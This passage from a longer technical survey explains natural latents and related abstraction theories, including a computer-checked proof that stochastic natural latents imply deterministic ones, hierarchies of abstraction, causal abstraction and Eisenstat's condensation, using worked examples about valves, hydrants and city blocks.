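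A stochastic latent can trade off mediation error against redundancy error. For example, a latent bit could match the valve and the log 95% of the time when they agree, and be a fair coin toss when they disagree. Its mediation error is 0.08 bits and its redundancy errors are about 0.095 bits each, for a total of 0.27 bits. The lowest total error for a deterministic latent is about 1.7 times as large.

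*Alfred Harwood's Shortform* also proves that if a latent is a function of both observables together, its redundancy errors are at most H(X₂|X₁) and H(X₁|X₂). But simple bounds like this are not enough for a general proof. For example, suppose two strings share their first thousand bits, and their other thousand bits are unrelated. The shared half is an exact natural latent, but a constant and a copy of either string each have an error of a thousand bits.

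By January 2026, Harwood and Gillen had almost proved the conjecture for two-valued observables whose values are equally likely, but had no good leads on the general case. They suggested that an automated theorem prover might solve it within a year or two.

### A proof checked by computer

Seven months later, on August 11, 2026, Lorell published a proof. He had spent about a month having AI models write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The theorem applies to any two observables with finitely many values. It guarantees that some function Γ of the observables satisfies the following inequality for every latent Λ:

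I(X₁; X₂ | Γ) + H(Γ | X₁) + H(Γ | X₂) ≤ C · [I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂)]

The constant C is the same for all pairs of observables. Lorell's proof gave C = 1771. Within weeks, others had reduced it to 698, 517, 96 and finally less than 7, in proofs that Lean also checked. A separate computer-assisted proof, not in Lean, shows that C must be greater than 2, so the earlier searches had missed the worst cases.

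A computer can check a proof without checking that the theorem is the one its author intended. One commenter raised this worry about Lorell's proof. Another answered it by using Lorell's files to prove his own Lean version of the conjecture, which he had written without AI before Lorell's proof appeared. He also ran the result through a stricter checker. This is good evidence that the conjecture is true as stated, but the original proof explained little about why, and Lorell declined to write it out in prose.

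The size of C determines when the theorem is useful. A constant latent is always available, and its total error is the mutual information of the observables. The theorem therefore improves on a constant only when the total stochastic error is less than 1/C of that mutual information. For Carol's two batches of 1,000 flips, the bias has a total stochastic error of 1 bit, and the batches have 3.9 bits of mutual information. With C = 7, she would need about 76,000 flips per batch for the theorem, applied to the bias, to improve on a constant. With C = 1771, the number of flips needed would have more than a thousand digits.

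The theorem also limits only the total error. A stronger version would require Γ to explain at least as much of the connection as Λ does, with redundancy errors at most a fixed multiple of those of Λ. The AI model Claude Opus 5 supplied a counterexample, which can be illustrated with the valve and its log. A latent that reveals the valve's state one time in a hundred, at random, and is otherwise blank explains 1% of the connection and has a total redundancy error of 0.005 bits. A constant explains none of the connection, and any other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, about a hundred times as much. An agent that replaces a stochastic latent with a deterministic one may therefore have to accept more of one kind of error to reduce another.

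### What depended on the conjecture

The guarantees about translation between agents never depended on Wentworth and Lorell's August proof. The central theorem has versions for stochastic and deterministic latents, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* restates both using mutual information. For deterministic latents, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* proves approximate minimality, maximality and uniqueness directly. Assuming determinism from the start shortens the proofs and improves the bounds, but resampling can no longer be used as a tool. Wentworth and Lorell took the same approach in their September 2025 paper, so the failure of the August proof did not affect the theorems in that paper.

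The conjecture matters for deriving these guarantees from data. A researcher who finds three variables that each approximately mediate between the other two has found a stochastic natural latent. Lorell's theorem implies that a deterministic one also exists, with a total error less than seven times as large. The claim that resampling does little harm is still false for KL divergence, even with this theorem.

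### Many observables

Wentworth and Lorell's error bounds get worse as the number of observables increases, so they group observables together, as they did with the 1,000 die rolls. Lean proofs now extend the new theorem to any number of observables, but the bound also depends on that number.

Suppose the crew has twenty independent readings of the valve, each wrong 10% of the time. If the crew combines readings into groups, the uncertainty that each group leaves falls quickly with its size:

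| Readings in each group | Uncertainty about the valve, in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.003 |

With ten readings in each group, the valve's state is very nearly a deterministic natural latent. Grouping can't make the guarantee worse, because a latent that makes all the readings independent also makes the groups independent, and a group reveals at least as much about the latent as any of its members.

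However, the guarantee then covers only what the groups have in common. If two readings in the same group share a fault, Bob need not have a concept of that fault. Alice and Bob also have to agree on the groups, just as they had to agree on the original observables.

### Nearly the same predictions

The approximate theorems still assume that Alice and Bob agree exactly on the probabilities of the observables. Small disagreements about these probabilities can produce very different natural latents.

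Suppose two archives each hold a million-bit file. Alice is almost certain that the second file is a copy of the first, and Bob is almost certain that the files are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, so the KL divergence between their predictions for the two million bits of data is only about 50 bits in either direction. But Alice's natural latent is the content of the file and Bob's is a constant, so the latents differ by a million bits even though both are accurate to about a billionth of a bit.

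This disagreement is small compared with the files, but fifty bits correspond to odds of about 10¹⁵ to one, and Alice and Bob hold opposite views at those odds. Comparing the two files once would almost certainly show them who was right. If the archives continue to work the same way, their predictions about later files will then agree, and so will their natural latents. But agents that never see both files could not correct their disagreement this way, even if their predictions looked close by the usual measure.

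### Is there always a largest redund?

Many pairs of observables have no good natural latent of either kind. For those pairs, we might still want the most informative latent that each observable nearly determines. An exact largest redund always exists, though it may be a constant. In May 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered another bounty, of $500 plus $500, on whether an approximately deterministic maximal redund always exists.

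The approximate question is harder because errors accumulate when redunds are combined. Suppose the two depots each list the states of 1,000 independent valves, and their entries for any one valve disagree about once in 15,000 times. For each valve, the second list leaves about 0.001 bits of uncertainty about the entry on the first. If the crew tolerates an error of 0.01 bits, any ten entries from the first list form an approximate redund. All 1,000 entries together have an error of about 1 bit, a hundred times the tolerance, so the crew can't combine all the acceptable redunds and expect the result to be acceptable.

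Lorell's theorem does not settle this question, because it compares a deterministic latent with stochastic latents that must also explain the connection between the observables. A redund may be useful without explaining that connection. For example, two depots' records might reliably agree on which station is running, while their other entries are related in ways that the station doesn't explain.

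## Do natural abstractions form one consistent hierarchy?

The theorems about mediators and redunds compare latents over the same observables. A multi-level modeler also needs latents over different observables, such as one for the houses on a street and another for the streets in a town, and the theorems don't cover how these fit together. In some worlds they form a tree, with each small thing belonging to exactly one larger thing, but in others the levels overlap and a tree would leave something out.

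### Levels from distance

One way to get levels of abstraction is to look farther from the source, where less information survives. Suppose a row of clerks copies a stamp and a date, each from the previous clerk's copy, and every clerk after the tenth leaves out the date. The natural latent between the original and the fifth copy is the stamp and the date, but between the original and the twentieth copy it is only the stamp.

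The levels along a single row are always nested like this. All the information the twentieth copy carries about the original has passed through the fifth, so the fifth copy is a mediator between them. By the central theorem, it determines any redund over the original and the twentieth copy, meaning anything that someone could work out from each of them alone.

But the summary depends on the row, as it did in the Telephone Theorem. If a second row keeps the date and drops the stamp, neither distant summary is a coarser version of the other. Distance therefore gives an ordered series of levels in each direction, but the levels may differ from one direction to another.

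### Latents over latents

Another way to get levels is to treat latents as observables and look for a natural latent over them. Suppose a country has a single standard for the thread on its fire hydrants, either coarse or fine, and each town paints all its hydrants either red or yellow. A street's record gives the thread, the color and whether the street's hydrant is frozen. The thread standard, each town's color and each hydrant's frozen state are independent, with both values equally likely. We compare two streets in Ashby with two in Barton.

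The natural latent over the two Ashby streets is the thread and Ashby's color. We can learn both from either street, and once we know them, one street gives us no more information about the other. The natural latent over the Barton streets is the thread and Barton's color. If we treat these two town latents as observables, the natural latent over them is the thread, which belongs to the whole country. We get the same answer by comparing one Ashby street directly with one Barton street, so the levels are consistent.

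Even here, the four streets have no natural latent. A redund over all four can contain only the thread, because an Ashby street doesn't reveal Barton's color. But the thread isn't a mediator, because the two Ashby streets still share a color given the thread. The hierarchy exists only if we first group the streets by town. If we instead pair each Ashby street with a Barton street, the latent over each pair is the thread, so this grouping doesn't recover the towns.

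### Errors along a chain of levels

In real records each level determines the next only approximately. Let X be a street's record, L the town latent and N the country latent. Then

H(N | X) ≤ H(L, N | X) ≤ H(L | X) + H(N | L)

The uncertainty about the country is at most the uncertainty about the town plus the uncertainty that the town leaves about the country. Bounds on redundancy errors therefore add along a chain. If each level misreports a one-bit variable 1% of the time, it adds about 0.08 bits to the bound. After three levels the bound is 0.24 bits, and the true value is about 0.19 if the errors are independent. After twelve levels the bound is 0.97 bits, which is almost uninformative for a one-bit variable, although the true value with independent errors is only about 0.49.

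Mediation is harder to carry upward. Let X_A and X_B be the complete records of Ashby and Barton, and L_A and L_B the town latents. If each town's record determines its latent, and each town latent determines N, then

I(X_A; X_B | N) = I(L_A; L_B | N) + I(L_A; X_B | L_B) + I(X_A; X_B | L_A)

The first term on the right is the mediation error between the town latents. The other two measure connections between the towns that bypass those latents, and the definition of a natural latent doesn't limit them.

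For example, suppose a tram line runs along one street in each town, and the data for those two streets record whether the trams are running instead of whether the hydrant is frozen. The town latents are still exact natural latents over their own streets, because only one street in each town has records of the trams. The thread is still an exact natural latent over the town latents. But the towns share 1 bit that the thread doesn't explain. If the records included a long tram timetable, the towns could share thousands of such bits, and every error in the hierarchy would still be zero.

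If the towns are connected only through their latents, the error of the whole three-level model is the sum of the mediation errors within each town and between the towns. Wentworth and Lorell prove a more general rule for combining Bayes nets, the Frankenstein rule. If several diagrams are consistent with the same ordering of the variables, a modeler can take each variable's incoming arrows from any of them, and the combined diagram's error is at most the sum of theirs. But each diagram has to cover all the variables, so the modeler still has to check for tram lines.

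### Four blocks and no tree

Now suppose the crew looks after four city blocks in a two-by-two grid. A water main runs under each row and a power cable under each column. Each main and each cable is equally likely to be working or broken, independently of the others. Each block has a record of whether it has water and whether it has power.

| Blocks compared | Natural latent |
|---|---|
| Northwest and northeast | The north main |
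| Southwest and southeast | The south main |
| Northwest and southwest | The west cable |
| Northeast and southeast | The east cable |
| Either diagonal pair | A constant |
| All four blocks | None |

A redund over all four blocks would have to be computable from the northwest block alone and from the southeast block alone. Those blocks are independent, so the redund must be a constant, and a constant explains none of the dependence among the blocks. That dependence amounts to 4 bits, because the four records contain 2 bits each, or 8 in total, but only 4 bits of information together.

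Allowing small errors doesn't help. Diagonal blocks share no information, so if each block determines a latent to within ε bits, the inequality for mediators and redunds limits the latent's entropy to 2ε bits. Such a latent leaves at least 4 − 8ε of the original 4 bits of dependence unexplained, which is at least 3.2 bits when ε = 0.1.

We also can't build a tree in stages. If we group the blocks by row, the latents are the two mains. The mains are independent, so the latent over them is a constant and the cables never appear. Grouping by column loses the mains instead. In a tree the northwest block would have a single parent, but it belongs equally to the north main and the west cable.

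The same thing happens when people belong to both families and organizations. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*, an online post from September 2025, includes the example of a person who works for a company and takes part in a political movement. The two share a member but may otherwise have little to do with each other.

One possible solution is to divide the observables differently. A commenter on *natural latents the math* described three boxes of donuts. All three have the same ratio of big to small, but only the first two have the same ratio of vanilla to chocolate. Another commenter suggested splitting each donut into its size and flavor. The sizes would then have a natural latent over all three boxes, even if the flavors did not. The crew could similarly split each block's record into water and power and keep two hierarchies.

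The commenter soon noticed a problem with this. Almost everything is slightly correlated with everything else, so a thorough enough search could probably find a common part in any collection. Given 200 each of car tires, trees, hydrogen atoms, wallpapers and philosophy papers, a good method should show that they aren't all examples of one thing.

Another commenter expected most of the right divisions to follow location in space and time, since an embedded agent's sensors and limbs are in particular places. That seems reasonable for separating one block from another, but it doesn't help with grouping them, because the northwest block is as close to its row neighbor as to its column neighbor.

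### A partial order instead of a tree

*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* proposes a procedure that allows for overlap. For every subset of the variables, it defines a new variable containing the information that all members of the subset share. It then removes from each new variable any information that a variable for a larger subset already contains, and deletes the new variables left empty. The remaining variables, which the post calls abstraction factors, form a partial order, in which some pairs are ranked and others are not.

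This procedure can handle both worlds. For the hydrants, it produces a tree with the thread at the top, the two colors below it and the frozen hydrants at the bottom. For the four blocks, it puts the two mains and the two cables side by side, with every block below one main and one cable.

The factors are smaller than the natural latents. The factor for Ashby is its color alone, while the natural latent over its streets is the color and the thread. The color is a natural latent only if we know the thread. According to the post, a factor may make little sense without the factors above it. "Toy" is a meaningful category of product, but what remains after we subtract everything that applies to products in general may not be meaningful.

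The post also points out that different parts of the world need not have the same levels. Earth has cells, organisms and societies, while Mars has far fewer layers of organization. So no single setting, such as a distance or an error tolerance, would move an entire world model up by one level.

The procedure assumes that shared information can always be separated out as a variable, which is often false, as in the noisy valve log example. It also works poorly for information that appears only in combinations of variables. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever exactly one of two valves is open. If the valves are independent and each is open half the time, any two of the three variables are independent, so no subset has any shared information to extract, even though any two determine the third. The post suggests adding such combinations to the list of variables, but notes that this uses three bits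 to describe a two-bit system.

### The redundancy lattice

Everyday concepts also need a looser form of redundancy. You can't tell from a single atom that it is part of a dog, but you can from a skull or a strand of DNA. A reply in the comments on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* acknowledged that requiring every observable to determine the latent is the wrong condition for most everyday abstractions, and called this an active topic of research.

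A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* proposed listing, for each latent, the groups of observables that each determine it. The latent is then a "redund" over that collection of groups. "Dog" would be a redund over a collection that includes the atoms of the skull and the atoms of a DNA strand. The north main is a redund over {northwest}, {northeast}, and the west cable is a redund over {northwest}, {southwest}. Such collections form the redundancy lattice, which information theorists use to divide up the information that several variables carry.

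The commenter preferred latents that many groups determine, and preferred those groups to be small. Together with mediation, these preferences might define which natural latents are Pareto optimal. A modeler could add the latents found so far to the list of observables and look for further latents over the expanded list, which would produce levels. The commenter thought this could help when several agents see different but overlapping parts of the world, because it would identify the latents they can all work out.

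The proposal included no theorem, and the guarantee that a mediator determines every redund doesn't always hold under it. Suppose we add a third record, a coin toss, to the two depots' sheets. Let R indicate whether the toss and the station match, meaning heads with East or tails with West. Either sheet, together with the toss, determines R. The station is a mediator over all three records, but it doesn't determine R.

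The guarantee fails here because the toss belongs to both groups. The exact version still holds when no observable belongs to every group. Given a mediator, the observables vary independently. Changing any one observable can't change R, because some group that excludes it already determines R. So R is constant given the mediator.

Any three of the four blocks reveal the state of both mains and both cables, and no block belongs to every group of three. So every mediator over the four blocks must determine both mains and both cables, which is everything in the records. A natural latent in this looser sense exists, but it doesn't summarize anything. To get useful summaries, the modeler has to break it up and attach each piece to the blocks it concerns, as Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation does.

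The lattice also grows very quickly. If we leave out collections in which one group contains another, 18 remain for three observables, 166 for four and 7,579 for five.

### Maps that respect actions

Natural latents describe probabilities, but the crew also needs to know what will happen when it turns a valve. Suppose the second depot copies the name of the running station from the first depot's sheet instead of checking for itself. The joint probabilities stay the same, and so does the natural latent. But a false entry on the first sheet will also appear on the second, which would not happen if both depots checked for themselves.

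Theories of causal abstraction deal with this directly. They start with two causal models, one detailed and one coarse, and a map τ from the detailed states to the coarse ones. *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) gives a standard requirement called interventional consistency. Intervening in the detailed model and then translating the outcome must give the same result as translating the intervention and performing it in the coarse model. Wentworth also started from causal abstraction, and *Abstraction 2020* includes several posts on it, one of which reviews work by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern.

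A summary can predict well and still fail this test. Suppose two mains supply the hospital, one with clean water and the other with rusty water. Normally the same pump drives both, so they carry equal amounts and the total flow is enough to predict the amount of rust. But the crew could produce a total flow of 10 with either main alone, so setting the total to 10 doesn't determine how much rust there will be. The coarse model is consistent only if we limit the crew to actions that keep the two flows equal.

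Researchers have proposed several versions of the requirement. In 2017 Paul Rubenstein and colleagues introduced exact transformations, which match particular detailed actions with coarse ones. In 2019 Beckers and Halpern introduced constructive abstraction, in which each coarse variable has its own separate group of detailed variables. Lorenz and Tull show in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) that both are cases of a more general definition. They divide abstractions into those that translate general questions from the coarse model to the detailed one and those that translate specific actions from the detailed model to the coarse one. They also note that there is no consensus on which version suits which situation.

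Constructive abstraction requires separate groups of variables, which is a problem for the four blocks. Coarse variables for the north main and the west cable would both need the northwest block's record. The crew can include both coarse variables only by splitting that record into water and power, as with the donuts.

Maps between models can be chained when they are exact and the actions correspond. Suppose the crew has a pipe model, a street model and a district model. If shutting a valve in the pipe model matches closing off a street in the street model, and that matches cutting off a district in the district model, then shutting the valve also matches cutting off the district. *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge* (2025) treats consistent abstractions as the arrows of a category, a mathematical structure in which any two arrows that meet end to end combine into a third.

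For inexact maps, *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proves that errors add at most linearly from the detailed model to the middle one to the coarse one. The proof assumes that the actions tested at each level are compatible. For example, someone might test the pipe model only when every pump is working, even though the street model's way of supplying the hospital sometimes involves switching one off. The measured errors would then not cover the actions the crew takes. As with the tram line, small errors at every level are not enough unless the levels are also compatible.

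Agreement between models doesn't ensure agreement with the world either. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives an example in which a model correctly predicts the effects of actions, but an abstraction of it that satisfies one of Beckers and Halpern's definitions does not. The paper argues that a modeler has to say which real actions count as which interventions. "Cut off Mill Street" could mean shutting a water valve or putting up a road barrier, and only shutting the valve leaves the residents without water.

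### Levels that predict themselves

Causal abstraction compares two existing models. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) addresses which coarse descriptions of a system should count as levels. The paper's guiding example is software, which follows its own rules regardless of the details of the transistors, as in Wentworth's "4+3" example.

Let X be the detailed history of a system and Z a coarse description of it. Rosas and colleagues call Z informationally closed if

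I(past of X; future of Z | past of Z) = 0

The details then don't help someone who has followed the coarse description predict its future. They prove that this is equivalent to causal closure, which they define as the coarse history containing every distinction that matters for the coarse future. But they warn that it supports conclusions about interventions only if X is a complete description of the system.

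One of their examples is a simulation of refugees moving between camps. If each person's chance of leaving depends only on the camp, and everyone follows the same rules, the current number of people in each camp is enough to predict later numbers. With 100 people and three camps, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ ways to assign people to camps but only 5,151 possible sets of totals. The totals are a good level for a modeler, but they aren't a natural latent between one day and the next, because today's numbers don't determine tomorrow's.

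A coarse description can seem self-contained even when lower-level information would improve its predictions. Suppose that each evening an operator tosses a coin to decide whether a pump will run two days later. A resident who sees only whether the pump is running sees a random sequence, and records of past days don't help predict the next one. But the operator already knows tomorrow's setting, which is 1 bit of information that the resident lacks. Rosas and colleagues give a four-state example with the same structure.

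They also find that testing for closure alone gives too many levels. Pure noise is closed because nothing helps to predict it, and two identical copies of a process count as two levels. They therefore group descriptions by the simplest machine that could generate each description's patterns, and recommend the hierarchy of these machines as a better guide to a system's organization.

These levels do not generally form a single sequence from fine to coarse. If the mains and the cables under the four blocks break down and recover independently, a history of the mains and a history of the cables are both closed, but neither is a coarser version of the other. Rosas and colleagues say that the closed descriptions form a sublattice of the lattice of all coarse descriptions. In the usual sense of "sublattice", this implies that combining two closed descriptions always gives another closed one. That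 is false, and they state it without argument in their proof.

For a counterexample, suppose a controller turns pump A on or off at random each morning and resets a hidden switch at random each day. If the switch was on "same" yesterday, pump B does what pump A does today, and if it was on "opposite," pump B does the reverse. The history of pump A is closed, because the switch doesn't help predict pump A. The history of pump B is closed too, because pump B is equally likely to be on or off each day, regardless of its history and the switch's position. But the combined history of both pumps is not closed, because today's switch position determines whether the pumps will match tomorrow, which is 1 bit of information that their past behavior doesn't contain.

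Part of the structure remains in a finite system whose next state depends only on its current one. A coarse description of such a system is self-contained if its current coarse state is enough to predict the next, whatever the finer details. Any two self-contained descriptions have a simplest self-contained description that includes both. But it may contain more information than the two combined, and for the pumps it is the complete state, including the switch. A crew with one reliable description for each pump may therefore need a third, more detailed description before it can use them together.

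## Can condensation organize many latent variables at once?

No tree can represent everything the four city blocks share, because each block depends on both a water main and a power cable. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, presented in a 2025 paper, instead attaches each latent variable to the group of observables it helps to explain, and these groups may overlap.

### Storing information so that questions are cheap

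*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) introduces the theory with the example of an information desk. The clerk relies on notebooks, each tagged with one or more questions. A visitor asks several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. Only the amount of text the clerk has to fetch matters, not the shelf space or the clerk's thinking.

Suppose fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations. If each notebook explains the equations, the clerk has to carry the same material twice for a visitor who asks about both subjects. A third notebook on differential equations, tagged with both subjects, avoids this. Binding the whole library into one volume would also remove the duplicates, but the clerk would then have to fetch all of it to answer one short question. Ordinary compression has the same problem, since it minimizes total length and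 people usually have to unpack a compressed file before they can look anything up.

In the formal version, each group A of observables has a latent Y_A, though most of these are usually constants. Anyone must be able to rebuild an observable exactly from the latents whose groups include it. A latent over a single observable holds whatever is peculiar to that observable. For a query about a set B of observables, the cost is what Eisenstat calls the conditioned score:

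χ(B) = Σ H(Y_A | every Y_C whose group C strictly contains A), summed over all groups A that overlap B

If A overlaps B, so does any larger group that contains A. The clerk therefore already has the larger groups' notebooks open, so χ(B) counts only the information that A's notebook adds to them. Since the open notebooks are enough to rebuild the observables in B, χ(B) can't be less than the entropy of those observables, H(X_B). A condensation is perfect if χ(B) = H(X_B) for every query B.

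The four blocks have a perfect condensation. The north main gets a notebook tagged for the two northern blocks, the west cable gets one tagged for the two western blocks, and so on. The table compares the number of bits read per query under this arrangement and others.

| Arrangement | One block | Two blocks on the same main | Two blocks on the same cable | Two diagonal blocks | Three blocks | All four |
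|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A notebook for each block | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Everything in one notebook | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A tree grouped by main, with the cables copied into each block's notebook | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| A notebook for each main and each cable | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Lowest possible | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

One commenter on *Condensation* worried that the best arrangement might be one notebook per question, which would make a poor theory of latent variables. Demski replied that this is not typical, and the first row of the table supports him.

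### When a perfect condensation exists

*Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) splits the excess cost of a query into two parts. Let L be all the latents the clerk reads to answer it. Then

χ(B) − H(X_B) = H(L | X_B) + [χ(B) − H(L)]

The first part is information in the notebooks that the requested records don't reveal. The second, a KL divergence, measures dependence among the notebooks that the larger groups don't explain. Neither can be negative, so a perfect condensation needs both to be zero for every query. This gives Eisenstat's two conditions, that each observable in a group determines the group's latent by itself, and that the latents form a Bayes net in which each latent's parents are the latents whose groups strictly contain its own.

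For two observables, these conditions amount to having an exact natural latent. The valve and its noisy log therefore have no perfect condensation. Demski notes that some observables don't even have an approximate one. One example is the alarm that sounds when exactly one of two valves is open. There is nothing to put in a notebook shared by the valves and the alarm, and three separate notebooks hold one bit too many. The inequality for mediators and redunds implies that every arrangement uses at least 1/13 of a bit too much on some query.

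### How far two condensations must agree

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation of the same observables, Alice with latents Y and Bob with latents Z. Let Y↑A be all of Alice's latents whose groups contain every member of A, and define Z↑A in the same way. Eisenstat's theorem is that Y↑A and Z↑A determine each other for every group A.

The proof repeatedly applies the central theorem about mediators and redunds. In a group of three observables, each one determines Y↑A. Bob can rebuild the first observable from his notebooks with tag 1, so those notebooks determine Y↑A, and so do his notebooks with tag 2. These two sets of notebooks are independent given the notebooks that have both tags. The notebooks with both tags are therefore a mediator and Y↑A is a redund, so the mediator determines Y↑A. Repeating the step with tag 3 shows that the notebooks with all three tags, which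 are Z↑A, determine Y↑A. Swapping Alice and Bob proves the other direction.

When the condensations are imperfect, each step adds an error:

H(Y↑A | Z↑A) ≤ Σ H(Y↑A | Xᵢ) + Σ (dependence left between Bob's notebooks at each step)

The first sum has one term for each observable in A, and the second has one fewer. If neither condensation uses more than ε excess bits on any query, the bound for a group of k observables is (2k − 1)ε. For two observables, this is 3ε. For a hundred observables and ε = 0.01, it is 1.99 bits, which may be more information than the latent contains.

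Eisenstat's general theorem helps here by using sets of observables instead of single ones. Suppose Alice's latent is the valve's state and the observables are the crew's twenty noisy readings of it. Either half of the readings leaves only 0.003 bits of uncertainty about the state. Bob's notebooks that have at least one tag from each half must then together determine the state to within 0.006 bits, plus one error term for dependence between notebooks. The match is less precise than with single observables, because these notebooks might include one about just two of the readings.

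*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) points out that agreement is also cumulative. Alice and Bob must agree on everything at or above a group, but they may divide it differently between levels. In the hydrant example, suppose both keep the country's thread standard in the top notebook. Alice's notebook for Ashby gives the color of its hydrants, while Bob's records whether they fit the pattern "coarse and red, or fine and yellow." Both condensations are perfect, and anyone who knows the thread can translate between the two Ashby notebooks. Without the thread, the Ashby notebooks share no information. The theorem therefore guarantees that Alice and Bob share a concept together with its context, which is weaker than sharing the concept alone. In the four-block example, nothing lies above the mains and cables, so any perfect condensation must have the north main as the latent for the two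 northern blocks.

### Relaxing the conditions

*Research Directions in Condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) defines an almost perfect condensation, which has a limited number of latents and only slight unexplained dependence among them. Any set that includes enough of the observations in a latent's group must nearly determine the latent, but a single observation need not, and rarely does.

The twenty readings meet this definition if "enough" means ten. But a query about one reading takes 1.47 bits, 1 for the valve and 0.47 for the reading's own error, although the reading's entropy is only 1 bit. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* proves that low scores imply small errors in Eisenstat's new conditions. The converse requires the extra assumption that each query covers enough of every relevant group, which fails for a query about one reading.

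How closely two almost perfect condensations match depends on whether their groups are well separated, meaning any two groups differ by many observables. If both condensations are well separated, Eisenstat expects their latents to match one to one. If only one is, each of its latents should match a cluster of the other's. If neither is, a few latents in each should determine any given latent in the other. He writes that theorems like these are provable, but the post does not state or prove one in full. His main example is a set of dice with unknown biases, where each observation could be the sum of two dice. He would like examples that are "a bit less artificial."

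### Comparison with natural latents

*A Summary of Condensation and its Relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows how to convert a natural latent into a condensation. The modeler puts the natural latent in the top notebook and each observable's full record in its own notebook. If the natural latent is accurate to within ε, answering any query requires reading at most 2ε more information than the minimum. The uniqueness of natural latents is then a special case of Eisenstat's theorem.

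Conversely, given a condensation, a modeler can take any set of observables and bundle all the latents that contribute to more than one of them. This bundle is a mediator, and if any one observable is missing, the rest still determine it. For the four blocks, the bundle consists of both mains and both cables. It is a natural latent in the usual sense only if nearly everything the observables share is in latents that contribute to all of them. This is true of the two northern blocks but not of all four.

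So condensation describes some worlds that have no natural latent, though Wentworth and Lorell's warning that a good latent may not exist applies to it too. It also requires more of Bob. A natural latent guarantees Alice a translation from any mediator Bob uses, however wasteful. Half of Eisenstat's theorem gives a similar guarantee. If Bob keeps the whole city in one volume, that volume still determines Alice's north main. But the volume has no separate entry for the main, and Bob's latents are guaranteed to resemble Alice's only if he is also efficient.

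A stochastic natural latent may include noise, such as the result of an unrecorded coin toss, without penalty, but in a condensation the clerk would have to read that extra bit for every query that involves the latent. Condensation therefore works like a deterministic natural latent, and it has the same problem with a coin's bias. Keeping 20 binary digits of the bias would add 15.6 unnecessary bits to a query about one batch of 1,000 flips, so the modeler has to decide how many digits are worth keeping.

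Demski found a further problem in a second version of the theory, which measures the length of actual strings instead of entropy. He explains in *Condensation and Relevance* (2026) that recording one flip takes at least one symbol, however biased the coin, so a notebook about the bias saves no space. The notebook becomes worthwhile if each question covers several flips, but Demski dislikes having to group flips this way and would rather count some symbols as shorter than others.

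### Doubts about the information desk

Demski considers the retrieval rules artificial. Visitors could combine several questions into one longer question, and clerks could use the top notebook to decide which others to fetch. But without the rules the problem becomes trivial, because it is best to write a separate compressed answer to every question and fetch only the one needed. He suggests penalizing the use of shelf space too, which would again favor shared notebooks. Nobody has worked out whether an agreement theorem would still hold with this change.

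Both theories also assume that someone has already divided the world into observables. Eisenstat prefers the term "given variables," since any division imposes a conceptual scheme, and Demski thinks of them as the questions an agent cares about. According to Demski, Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective and wants to explain how agents can share concepts without assuming a universally correct set. Demski notes that the mathematics doesn't reflect this aim, because it gives conditions under which one set of latents is correct up to relabeling. But that set is correct only for the chosen questions, so Eisenstat's view and his theorem seem compatible.

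### Levels, or a catalog?

In some cases, condensation recovers the levels that people would expect. Gillen and Chiang describe 36 points in four clusters, which are arranged in two groups. Their best model has a latent for the shape all the clusters share, one for each group's center, one for each cluster's center and one for each point's scatter. Models that predict each point from the previous ones, or generate all 36 from a single list of numbers, use more information than necessary on most queries.

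Kirchner tried the score on artificial data with seven hidden flags: one for all eight positions in a sequence, one for each half, and one for each adjacent pair. He used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks data into features of which only a few are active at a time. The features it found got 86% of the way to the score of the true flags. This supports the score as a way to rank models, but Kirchner had not tested whether two models with good scores agree.

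Levels are harder to separate when they are close in scale. Eisenstat gives the example of a picture of a tree, with one latent for its overall shape and others for its branches. Unless the tree is much larger than a branch, an agent may need to look at the branch to determine the tree's shape, so the two latents are hard to separate. He also considers a random walk. Suppose a reservoir's level rises or falls by one unit each day at random. Alice summarizes the year by the level on day 180, then by the levels halfway through each part, and so on, while Bob divides the year at other days. If Bob has the levels for days 176 and 184, his uncertainty about the level on day 180 is about 1.5 bits, compared with about 4.8 bits for someone who knows only the level at the start of the year. Together, Bob's latents nearly contain Alice's, but no single one of his matches any of hers. Eisenstat would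 like a similar analysis of magnets near their critical temperature, where patterns of every size occur together, but does not have one.

The order among latents also has a narrower meaning than "high-level" usually does. A latent is higher if it concerns more of the observables, but it need not summarize the latents below it. The thread standard can't be calculated from the towns' colors. The crew could make a coarser model by discarding notebooks with few tags, but the number of tags depends on what the city records, so a frozen hydrant with a hundred sensors would keep its notebook while a town with ten streets might lose its notebook.

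Many high-level facts are calculated from low-level ones. For example, the hospital has water only if two valves are both open. If the crew observes only the valves, which are independent, condensation gives each valve its own notebook and creates none for the hospital's supply. If the crew also records the hospital's taps, sprinklers and boilers, the supply gets a notebook, because each of these reveals it. But the arrangement doesn't use the rule that links the supply to the valves, so a query about everything requires 2.81 bits, even though the valves' states take only 2 bits and determine all the rest. No other arrangement is perfect either, since a valve and a tap are dependent but have no informative redund.

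Condensation therefore mainly records which observables share which information. It includes a high-level fact, such as the temperature of a gas, when that fact can be read from many separate parts. When the fact depends on how the parts combine, getting from one level to the other requires a separate rule.

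## How should an agent move between levels that disagree?

A crew that can translate between its street map and its pipe map still has to decide which one to use. The pipe map is more accurate but takes longer to read, and most jobs don't need it.

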